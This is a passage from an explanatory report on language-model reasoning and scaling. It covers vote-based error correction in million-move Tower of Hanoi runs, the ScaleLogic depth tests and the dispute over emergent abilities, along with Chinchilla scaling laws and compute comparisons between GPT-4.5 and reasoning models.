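The same approach worked when a program supplied the missing information. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training. For each move, a separate call gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the new position.

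The model got about one move in a thousand wrong, which would ruin a million-move solution almost immediately. For each move, the system therefore collected answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes. If there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each vote is correct 99.9% of the time, requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of getting every move right, and requiring a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance. Meyerson and colleagues required three, and their system made no mistakes. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task would need only a slightly larger lead.

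Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In two runs over the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong both times, although one move in the full puzzle took 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Roughly 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong.

The error rate for single moves stayed about the same as the team added disks, unlike in Apple's long answers, possibly because the model had the current position available for each move. Apple's answer format lists only the moves, so a model that is 100 moves in has to reconstruct the position from the list, unless it has written the position down elsewhere. Writing the position after every move also helps researchers tell a badly chosen move from a bookkeeping mistake. *LEAD* (2026) uses such a format to do this in the Tower of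 Hanoi and Checker Jumping.

Part of Apple's claim survives these tests. Reasoning models of early and mid-2025 couldn't reliably carry out a few hundred moves of a familiar procedure in one answer, although they had enough room to write them out. Apple's suggestion that these models may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning" goes further than the evidence. The River Crossing results were misleading, and a weaker model completed a million moves once a program kept track of the position and counted votes. But the program did an important part of the work, so Meyerson's result doesn't show that a model can stay accurate for that long within a single chain of thought.

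### Setting the number of steps directly

The Tower of Hanoi mixes length with familiarity, since the method is well known. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called ScaleLogic that controls the number of dependent steps. Each problem lists facts and rules and offers four conclusions, only one of which follows. In a small example, Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, anything with both properties is a mammal, and no mammal is a bird. It takes two steps to conclude that Alice isn't a bird, so the problem has depth 2. The real problems use invented words, so knowledge about animals doesn't help.

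To make a problem, the generator starts from four conclusions and works backwards, adding the facts and rules that each one needs until the proofs reach the chosen depth. It then breaks three of the proofs by removing or reversing a single statement. A model has to follow a proof most of the way to tell whether it is broken. Wang and colleagues also vary the logic, from plain "if-then" rules to a version with "and", "or", "not" and "for all".

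Six models were tested on the richest version, with 30 problems at each depth from 4 to 32. GPT-4o was close to guessing by depth 8 and DeepSeek-V3.1, used without reasoning, by depth 20. The four reasoning models lasted longer but got much worse beyond depth 12. Only Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B was still better than chance at depth 32.

Wang and colleagues' term "frontier models" is generous for these six. None is from Anthropic or Google, and the two from OpenAI are GPT-4o, from 2024, and the small GPT-5.4 mini. The results are a reasonable guide to strong open models of early 2026, but not to the best models available now.

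The team then trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on the same kind of problem, using a variant of GRPO that rewards only the right answer. When trained on problems up to depth 14, it still got 40% right at depth 28. Among the six larger models, only Qwen3.5-397B, which has about a hundred times as many parameters, did as well. Guessing gives 25%, so neither model is reliable at that depth. For the larger model, 40% is 12 right answers out of 30, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

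A model's score on unfamiliar problems depends heavily on how much practice it has had with that kind of problem. A small model trained on ScaleLogic could keep up with large models that weren't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed 31 moves of the Tower of Hanoi but not 11 of River Crossing, and Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the model had seen less of River Crossing, since examples of it are probably rarer on the web.

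Practice extended the model's reach, but only up to a point. The two models trained on the deepest problems, up to depths 12 and 14, fell to chance at about three times their training depth. Deeper training also costs more. The number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy followed

T ∝ D^γ

where D is the depth and γ depends on the logic. With plain "if-then" rules, γ was 1.05, so doubling the depth roughly doubled the training. With the richest logic it was 2.60, so doubling the depth took about six times as much. The cost rises steeply, but the team found no depth at which training stopped working. For the richest logic they went no further than depth 14, so a limit could still lie beyond that.

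### Whether the practice carries over

If training on ScaleLogic made a model reason more deeply in general, the model should also do better on other tasks. After this training, the average score of Wang's 4-billion-parameter model on eight maths, science and general benchmarks rose from 49.4% to 60.1%, and its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 21.7% to 43.8%. Training on plain "if-then" problems raised the average by at most 2.6 points, even at much greater depths, so the variety of the logic mattered more than the length of the proofs.

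The training method also mattered. A copy of the model trained to imitate correct proofs got 97% of new ScaleLogic problems right, compared with 90% for a copy trained on the same problems with reinforcement learning. But the first copy's average on the eight benchmarks fell to 24%, while the second's rose to 56%. A model can therefore handle long proofs of one kind very well while losing much of its general ability.

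One of the team's examples suggests what did carry over. The problem asks how many whole numbers k from −500 to 500 give the equation log(kx) = 2 log(x + 2) exactly one real solution. Squaring and rearranging gives a quadratic equation. The untrained model's working required the quadratic to have only one solution, which led to the answer 2. The trained model's working also allowed for a quadratic with two solutions, only one of which is valid in the original equation. This happens for every negative k, and k = 8 also works, which gives the correct answer, 501. The trained model was right in seven of eight attempts and the untrained model in none.

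The trained model succeeded by checking a case the other model had overlooked, which isn't the same as following a longer chain. None of the eight benchmarks controls how many steps depend on earlier ones, so their scores can't show whether a model that learned to follow longer logic proofs would also get further in the Tower of Hanoi. The gains look like better reasoning habits, and greater depth has been demonstrated only on ScaleLogic's own problems.

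### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In 2023, writing out steps lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, and the models Apple tested sometimes did better on small puzzles with reasoning switched off.

Shojaee and colleagues looked for the cause in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning. Their prompt had told the model to write out a complete list of moves whenever it considered a solution. They extracted every list, ran it through the puzzle simulator, and noted how far into the reasoning it appeared. With one to four disks, later lists tended to be wrong more often. With five to seven disks, later lists were slightly more likely to be right, and with eight or more, almost all lists were wrong. They concluded that on easy puzzles the model finds the answer early and then wastes effort on wrong alternatives.

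The counting method exaggerates this effect because it keeps only the first copy of any list of moves the model repeats. If the model solves three disks correctly, tries a wrong alternative, and then returns to its first solution, the analysis leaves out the return and ends with the wrong list. On an easy puzzle with one natural solution, almost any new list after the correct one will be wrong. The comparison between reasoning switched on and off doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that reasoning can fail to help on easy tasks.

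In Meyerson's results, long answers were wrong far more often than short ones, but the length may not have caused the errors, since a model that gets confused about a move probably writes more. Feng and colleagues' experiment with abandoned attempts is better evidence of cause and effect, and it suggests that false starts are the harmful part of long reasoning.

In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) offer a theory of when extra steps help. They treat answering as a choice among N possible answers and argue that the error grows as a constant times N^(2/d), where d is the number of dimensions in which the model's internal representation of the text varies. A chain of thought replaces this choice with n smaller ones, each among m options, so that mⁿ = N. The steps' errors add up to at most the same constant times n × m^(2/d).

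With d = 4, the exponent is one half, and the relative errors are:

| Possible answers | Answer at once | Steps with 8 options | Steps with 4 options | Steps with 2 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8.0 | 5.7 (2 steps) | 6.0 (3 steps) | 8.5 (6 steps) |
| 4,096 | 64.0 | 11.3 (4 steps) | 12.0 (6 steps) | 17.0 (12 steps) |

Breaking a choice into a few steps helps, but many tiny steps add more chances to go wrong than they remove. The best number of options per step is e^(d/2), or about 7 here. With only 64 possible answers, six yes-or-no steps are worse than choosing directly, which fits the finding that reasoning can hurt on simple tasks.

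However, the theory's predictions depend heavily on d. If d were 20, the best step would have about 22,000 options. AIME problems have only 1,000 possible answers, so the theory would then predict that written reasoning lowers AIME scores. In fact, it raises them greatly. Either d is small in practice or the theory leaves out the main benefit of written steps on such problems. If it does leave something out, that is most likely the serial computation the steps add, which a problem can require even when it has few possible answers.

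## Whether scale brings sudden new abilities, shown by three-digit addition

Before written reasoning became the norm, developers improved language models mainly by making them larger and training them for longer. As they did, some abilities seemed to appear suddenly. The standard example is adding two three-digit numbers, such as 687 + 512, without writing out any steps.

The three-digit addition results come from GPT-3, a family of models of different sizes that OpenAI introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats the commonly quoted scores. The model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, the one with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

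Newer models have scored higher. In *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025), open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters got at least 98.5% of three-digit sums right, though the test was easier than GPT-3's because none of the sums needed carrying.

*A Survey on GPT-3* (2022) lists how the largest GPT-3 model did on longer numbers, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

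| Digits in each number | Right without examples | Right with examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.9% | 100% |
| 3 | 34.2% | 80.4% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 25.5% |
| 5 | 0.65% | 9.3% |

The 80% figure therefore depends on the examples in the prompt. Some researchers think that larger models get predictably better at using such examples, and that this explains many of the apparent jumps in ability.

### What counted as emergent

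The word "emergent" became common after Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On a graph, the score stays near chance as models grow, then climbs well above it past some size.

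Two of their other examples:

- Word in Context is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla stayed at chance even at their largest sizes, and so did Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters. PaLM with 540 billion parameters did much better.
- TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions. DeepMind's Gopher was at chance until it reached 280 billion parameters, where it scored more than 20% above chance. No GPT-3 model got above chance, but the test's developers had selected the questions against GPT-3 models.

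For three-digit addition, Wei and colleagues put the threshold at 13 billion parameters, where GPT-3 got 8% right. Krakauer and colleagues describe that score as only a slight improvement and place the sudden change at 175 billion. There was no GPT-3 model between those two sizes, which differ by a factor of 13, so we can't tell from these results how sudden the change was.

### Why parameters and data have to grow together

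While scores on single tasks jumped, the loss, which pretraining minimises, fell very smoothly. The loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token of a text. If the model gave the actual next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and the overall loss is the average over many tokens. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives equal probability to each of 32,000 tokens has a loss of 10.37.

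A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the training run. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) reports that the first large study of scaling laws, by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, found that loss falls roughly as a power of the parameters, the data and the compute. The 2020 study favoured using extra compute to add parameters, and GPT-3 and Gopher were built that way.

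Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that such models had seen far too little text. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives the formula they fitted, usually known as the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

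N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having limited parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having limited data. A, B, a and b are fitted constants. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP.

Suppose both penalties start at 0.20 and both exponents are one third, which is close to the published fits. An eightfold increase then halves a penalty.

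| Change | Compute | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Total above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1× | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Parameters × 2 | 2× | 0.159 | 0.200 | 0.359 |
| Data × 2 | 2× | 0.200 | 0.159 | 0.359 |
| Both × 2 | 4× | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.317 |
| Parameters × 4 | 4× | 0.126 | 0.200 | 0.326 |
| Both × 8 | 64× | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Parameters × 64 | 64× | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.250 |

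How a developer divides extra compute between parameters and data hardly matters at four times the compute, but at 64 times, the run that adds only parameters is clearly worse. No number of parameters can bring its total below 0.20, because the data penalty doesn't change.

The best split follows from the formula. At a fixed budget, 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. The parameter penalty then shrinks by about a% of itself, and the data penalty grows by about b% of itself. The budget is well spent when the two changes cancel:

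a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

If the exponents are equal, the penalties must be equal too, and they stay equal only if parameters and data grow by the same factor. Each then grows as the square root of compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a 7% improvement over Gopher.

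Wei and colleagues give the training compute of the GPT-3 models with 13 and 175 billion parameters, and both figures imply about 300 billion tokens of training text. So the jump in accuracy from 8% to 80% came from more parameters and the compute needed to train them, not from more data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the usual rule as 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, 300 billion tokens suit a model of about 15 billion parameters, and OpenAI could have used the large model's compute better by training about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Adding parameters improved addition even though it was an inefficient way to reduce the loss.

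### What later work changed in the scaling laws

The principle of balancing model size and training data has held up better than the exact ratio. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out that Hoffmann's team got very different estimates of the best model size for Gopher's compute budget. One method and dataset gave 40 billion parameters, and a different method and dataset gave 73 billion. Those sizes allow about 60 and 18 tokens per parameter.

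Hoffmann's team also never released the raw results of its main set of runs, so Besiroglu and colleagues had to read them off the published graphs, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) explains. They considered the original margins of error implausibly narrow, but their own fit still supports splitting compute equally between parameters and data. The 2025 robustness study found that the original paper's parameter counts disagree with one another by up to 15.2%, but correcting for this hardly changed the recommended ratio.

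The law also describes how to minimize training compute, which isn't always a developer's goal. Every answer uses compute in proportion to the model's size, so a developer that expects many users does better with a smaller model trained on more text. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) gives this as the reason many open models have fewer parameters for their data than the law suggests.

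When new text runs out, a developer can train on the same text again or add parameters, both with diminishing returns. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* reports that repeating the data is the better choice until the benefit of repetition levels off.

*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gadre and colleagues that predicts a model's average score on many tasks from its loss. That average can rise steadily even when scores on individual tasks jump, so we can't use it to forecast when a model will learn to add.

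### One smooth improvement, scored in two ways

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. If each of n digits is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability pⁿ, which is p⁴ for a four-digit answer such as 1,199. Invented values of p that rise with model size give results close to GPT-3's published scores.

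| Model | Each digit right | Digits right on average, out of 4 | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 1.2 | 1% |
| Medium | 55% | 2.2 | 9% |
| Large | 95% | 3.8 | 81% |

As models grow, the number of digits they get right in three-digit addition rises steadily. The share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. A small error rate per move looks like a collapse in the Tower of Hanoi for the same reason.

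Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the model's answer into the right one. With this score, the models improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test questions, because a model that is right once in 500 tries will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. With enough questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

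Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. Exact match gives no credit for a partly correct answer, and multiple-choice grading gives one point if the model puts the highest probability on the right option. Suppose there are two options, and four models of increasing size give the right one probabilities of 45%, 49%, 51% and 55%. Their multiple-choice grades are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their Brier score, which here is the squared gap between 1 and the probability given to the right option, improves smoothly from 0.30 to 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20. When the researchers switched Google's LaMDA models to the Brier score, the jumps in performance disappeared. They could also produce new "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

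The formula is only approximate, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, because digit errors aren't independent. It also doesn't capture the drop in GPT-3's accuracy per digit as sums get longer. If every answer has one digit more than the numbers in the question, the largest model's scores correspond to 95% accuracy per digit on three-digit sums, 76% on four-digit sums and 67% on five-digit sums.

Models' accuracy at addition may depend partly on how familiar the numbers are. *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that models do arithmetic more accurately with numbers that occur more often in their training text. GPT-3's tokenizer also split long numbers at unpredictable places, which makes it harder for the model to line up the digits.

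### Objections to the mirage explanation

Edit distance shows that a model is getting closer to the right sum, but for anyone who needs the sum, a near miss like 1,189 is as useless as 4,000. Judged by whether the whole answer is right, GPT-3 did go from useless to fairly good between two model sizes. This is consistent with Schaeffer's argument that nothing sudden happened inside the models.

Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring problem a year earlier. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer improved in small models while accuracy was still at chance. But they pointed out that this doesn't explain why accuracy jumps or let anyone predict the model size at which it will. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought Schaeffer's work didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence.

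The smaller models' scores closely predict GPT-3's jump. In Schaeffer's formula, −ln(accuracy) equals the number of digits times the loss per digit, so it should fall as a fixed power of the parameter count. It is 4.6 for the model with 6.7 billion parameters and 2.5 for the one with 13 billion. Extending this trend to GPT-3's 175 billion gives 0.24, or 79% accuracy. The actual score was 80%.

This match is partly luck. The smallest score is rounded to 1%, and the forecast would be 87% if it were really 0.5%, or 71% if it were 1.5%. Schaeffer and colleagues also proposed the formula in 2023, when the results were already known, so the forecast wasn't made beforehand. Still, the match suggests the jump in addition was predictable in principle, provided the smaller models scored above zero and the forecaster picked the right formula.

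Word in Context is a better example of real surprise. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and scores had stayed flat across the smaller models. Its developers, who had full access to those models, suspected that the design or training objective was to blame and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. They were wrong, as PaLM then succeeded with much the same kind of design as GPT-3, only larger.

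Some abilities may also have a hard threshold however they are scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers, and presents this as a strong counterargument to Schaeffer. Sanford and colleagues' earlier result on chained lookups is similar. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that some sudden jumps remain under continuous scores. For example, training runs that differ only in their random starting point can split into two groups, one that has learned a task and one that hasn't.

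These results show that sharp thresholds are possible, but a minimum number of layers doesn't explain three-digit addition. Baeumel and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B, which has fewer parameters than the GPT-3 model that scored 8%, does the relevant computation in about ten of its layers. They identified separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. Putting the units group's activity from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change only the last digit, giving 573. Across the models and digits they tested, such swaps changed the answer as intended in 7.5 to 68.5% of cases, so the groups affect the answer but don't fully determine it.

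The Llama result also limits how far the table of digit probabilities applies today. Llama 3 writes a three-digit answer as one token, so it doesn't have to get several tokens right in a row. It still seems to work out each digit separately inside the network.

### Loss thresholds and phase transitions

In 2024, Du and colleagues proposed comparing models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. They found that models with the same loss did about equally well on later tests, even if they had reached it with different numbers of parameters and amounts of data. On some tests, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a particular value, even when the scores were continuous.

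Wei and colleagues' MMLU figures fit this idea. GPT-3 clearly beat chance at 175 billion parameters, Gopher at 280 billion and Chinchilla at 70 billion. These parameter counts differ by up to a factor of four, but the training compute was similar. Chinchilla seems to have made up for its smaller size with more data. A loss threshold would explain why abilities don't appear at a fixed parameter count.

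It doesn't make the threshold predictable, though, because someone has to train a model past that point to find it. Comparing losses between model families is also unreliable, because a loss depends on the text used to measure it and on the model's training data. A lower loss doesn't always mean better answers either. On TruthfulQA, larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat human falsehoods.

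Other researchers compare these jumps to phase transitions, such as water turning to steam, where a small change in temperature reorganises the whole system. One known case in neural networks is grokking, where a small network trained on remainder arithmetic first memorises its examples and does no better than chance on new ones. Much later, it starts to get the new ones right within a short stretch of training.

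Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for something similar in a network with only 3.6 million parameters, which learned to write Shakespeare-like text letter by letter. The loss fell smoothly, but the length of the words and the number of correct ones changed abruptly early in training. They regard this as a real reorganisation and argue that their measures avoid Schaeffer's criticism. That is doubtful for the count of correct words, because a word is correct only if every letter is, just as a sum is right only if every digit is. The experiment also follows one small network, trained on one collection of texts, during training instead of comparing networks of different sizes.

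Shu and colleagues define emergence mathematically, calling a network design emergent if its performance approaches a limit as data, parameters and training steps all grow without bound. By this criterion, designs like GPT-2's are emergent but designs like GPT-1's are not. The criterion may help in choosing designs that scale well, but it changes the meaning of "emergent". A design could meet the criterion and still improve gradually on every task, so the theory can't be used to predict whether addition should appear suddenly.

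The dispute is partly about what "emergence" means. Krakauer and colleagues argue that a jump in accuracy has little to do with emergence as physicists and biologists use the term. They would reserve the word for cases where a network forms a new, simpler internal description that makes it better at a task. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks that neural networks have emergent properties because nobody can derive their behaviour from that of single neurons, and that the debates about scores and loss thresholds miss this. Neither definition requires a sudden jump. Wei's narrower question about prediction is more useful to someone who wants to know what the next larger model will be able to do.

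### How better data lowered the thresholds

Wei and colleagues warned that the scale at which an ability appears depends on how the model is trained and is not fixed for that ability. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion performed near chance, but PaLM did better than chance with only 62 billion. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM did better because its training text contained more program code and more languages, and because it split numbers into single digits. Nobody has tested these differences separately, because each test would require another large training run.

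A language model's accuracy at arithmetic depends heavily on how the numbers are written. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) trained GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, on sums with the numbers broken down into their digits. The trained model was highly accurate on four- and five-digit sums, where GPT-3 did poorly. GPT-2 was trained specifically on this skill, while GPT-3 had picked up addition from general text, so the result doesn't make GPT-2 the better model. It does show that a much smaller network can learn the skill. The method didn't work for multiplication.

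The model size needed for instruction following, the ability to carry out a task described in words, also fell. Google researchers first found that training on examples of instructions helped only models with about 68 billion parameters or more. Others soon got it to work with 11 billion. People then preferred the answers of OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained partly on human feedback, to those of much larger models.

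In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting also helped only large models. It began to help at 68 billion parameters for LaMDA on maths word problems, and at 62 billion for PaLM on StrategyQA, a test of multi-step reasoning about general knowledge.

The arithmetic behind the addition table may explain why the benefit of writing out steps seems to appear suddenly at a certain model size, even if accuracy on each step improves gradually. Suppose a problem takes four steps, and a model that answers at once is right 10% of the time. If it gets each written step right half the time, its chain succeeds only 6% of the time, so writing out the steps lowers its accuracy. At 80% per step, the chain succeeds 41% of the time. Nobody had measured the accuracy of individual steps well enough to confirm this explanation, and Wei and colleagues doubted that it would account for everything.

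The threshold applied to prompting, where a model had to pick up the method from a few examples. When Nye and colleagues trained models on worked scratchpads, writing out the steps of eight-digit addition helped models with as few as about 40 million parameters. This is 1,700 times smaller than the threshold for LaMDA on word problems, although addition is a much simpler task. Later, small models such as the 1.5-billion-parameter one that DeepSeek distilled from R1 learned to reason at length from better training examples.

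Model size determined which models could first reason in writing without being taught, and data later determined how small a model could be and still do it. A larger model may be able to skip some steps, as Claude Opus 4.5 can on easy competition problems, but results on arithmetic show that scale hasn't replaced written steps. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested models on calculations and counted an answer as right if its first 15 significant digits matched. At its lowest reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 76.6% of additions and 14.2% of multiplications right. At its highest, it got 98.4% and 97.8%.

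## What more training compute bought, from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6 Astra

Up to GPT-4, OpenAI trained each new generation of its GPT models with roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. By early 2025 it could also use compute to give an existing model more reinforcement learning. OpenAI released one model of each kind within a month of each other and published scores for both on the same tests.

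### GPT-4.5 and o3-mini side by side

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. In *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), the company called it an example of scaling up pretraining and stressed that it doesn't reason in writing before it answers. It had received ordinary further training, including reinforcement learning from people's ratings of its answers, but not the kind of practice that produced o1.

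OpenAI hasn't published the model's size. Fortune (2025) reported outside guesses of 4 to 5 trillion parameters. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster of machines had enough computing power for the run. OpenAI spread it over several clusters, aiming for a tenfold jump.

The reasoning model in OpenAI's comparison is o3-mini, a small model running at its highest effort setting.

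| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions), right | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
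| SimpleQA, invented answers | 61.8% | 37.1% | 80.3% |

The larger training run made GPT-4.5 better than GPT-4o on every row. But o3-mini was far ahead on maths and bug fixing, the skills developers were competing over. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at the research institute Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and saw that as "a big disaster".

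GPT-4.5's clearest advantage is in factual recall. Part of its lead over o3-mini probably comes from o3-mini's small size, so the full-sized o1 is a fairer comparison. On SimpleQA, o1 got 47% of the questions right and invented answers to 44%, which is better than GPT-4o, o1's likely starting point, but worse than GPT-4.5. Reasoning training also improved factual recall, but by less than additional pretraining did.

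GPT-4.5's accuracy and hallucination rate on SimpleQA add up to 99.6%. If both are shares of all the questions, the model almost never declined to answer, and its hallucination rate was lower because it answered more questions correctly. For o1 the two figures add up to 91%, so it seems to have left about 9% of the questions unanswered.

DeepSeek-R1, with only 37 billion active parameters, scored 71.5% on GPQA, practically the same as GPT-4.5. Even DeepSeek-V3, which had no reasoning training of its own, scored 39.2% on the AIME, slightly more than GPT-4.5. But according to Epoch AI, DeepSeek had partly trained V3 on the output of an early reasoning model, so its score doesn't show what pretraining alone can do.

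Larger pretraining runs seem to have still been improving scores when GPT-4.5 came out. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, estimates the effect of compute from Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which have 1 to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months of each other. Their training methods were similar, so differences in their scores should mostly reflect compute. Extending that trend from GPT-4 to ten times the compute gives about the scores that GPT-4.5 got, or slightly lower ones. The check is loose because GPT-4.5 came out two years after GPT-4 and also had better methods, which should have put it above the trend.

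### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

The compute figures for these models are outside estimates. Transformer estimates that GPT-5 would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP if it had followed the old pattern of a hundredfold increase per generation, which implies about 10²⁵ for GPT-4. GPT-4.5, at ten times that, would be near 10²⁶. xAI's Grok 3, also from February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, tens of times as much as GPT-4.

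GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until late 2024, developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for later training on most models. Epoch AI illustrates this with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training for GPT-4.5. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million could bring a model to the same overall performance after only $20 million of pretraining.

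This doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't simply give GPT-4.5 the reasoning training. Epoch AI suggests several reasons:

- Reinforcement learning takes a lot of trial and error, and each trial is slower and dearer on a larger model.
- It needs high-quality practice problems, which take time to write.
- OpenAI was in a hurry, because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and people had expected a GPT-5 since 2023.
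- A smaller model is also cheaper to run for users.

All of this is inferred from outside OpenAI, which hasn't confirmed it, and the estimates cover only the final training run. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than GPT-4.5 did, even though its final run was smaller. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI.

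### Counting reasoning as extra pretraining

The claim that reasoning methods can replace nine-tenths of the pretraining comes from an attempt to put both kinds of training on one scale. About a year after o1 appeared, Epoch AI asked how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match it. It calls the answer the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = (pretraining compute that would give the base model the reasoning model's score) / (base model's actual pretraining compute)

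To find the numerator, Epoch AI plots benchmark scores against pretraining compute for one family of models, such as the GPT series, and fits an S-shaped curve. It then reads off the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score. For o1 on GPQA, this gives a gain of about 9.

OpenAI's AIME scores allow a small version of the calculation. If accuracy follows the simplest S-curve, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies a model's odds (right answers divided by wrong ones) by the same factor.

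| Model | Score | Odds | Compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 0.10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 36.7% | 0.58 | 5.7 times |
| o1 | 74% | 2.85 | 28 times |

If GPT-4.5 had ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4o, one tenfold increase multiplies the odds by 5.7, and two multiply them by about 32. Multiplying them by 28 would then take slightly less than two tenfold increases, or about 80 times GPT-4o's compute. But nobody outside OpenAI knows the actual ratio between the two models' compute. If it was five, multiplying the odds by 28 would take about 22 times GPT-4o's compute, and if it was twenty, about 310 times.

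Epoch AI has more data points, but similar problems. It had to guess which base model each reasoning model came from, and o3, for instance, may have started from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. It also fitted one curve to models of different ages, which probably makes the gain look too small because developers learned to get more out of the same compute over time. Its estimates range from 1 to 100, with about 10 in the middle.

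The gain also combines two effects, because a reasoning model is trained differently and writes much more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and another 10 to 20 times as many when it reasons at length. Epoch AI compared that model with its reasoning on and off, and attributed about half of the gain to the training and half to the longer answers.

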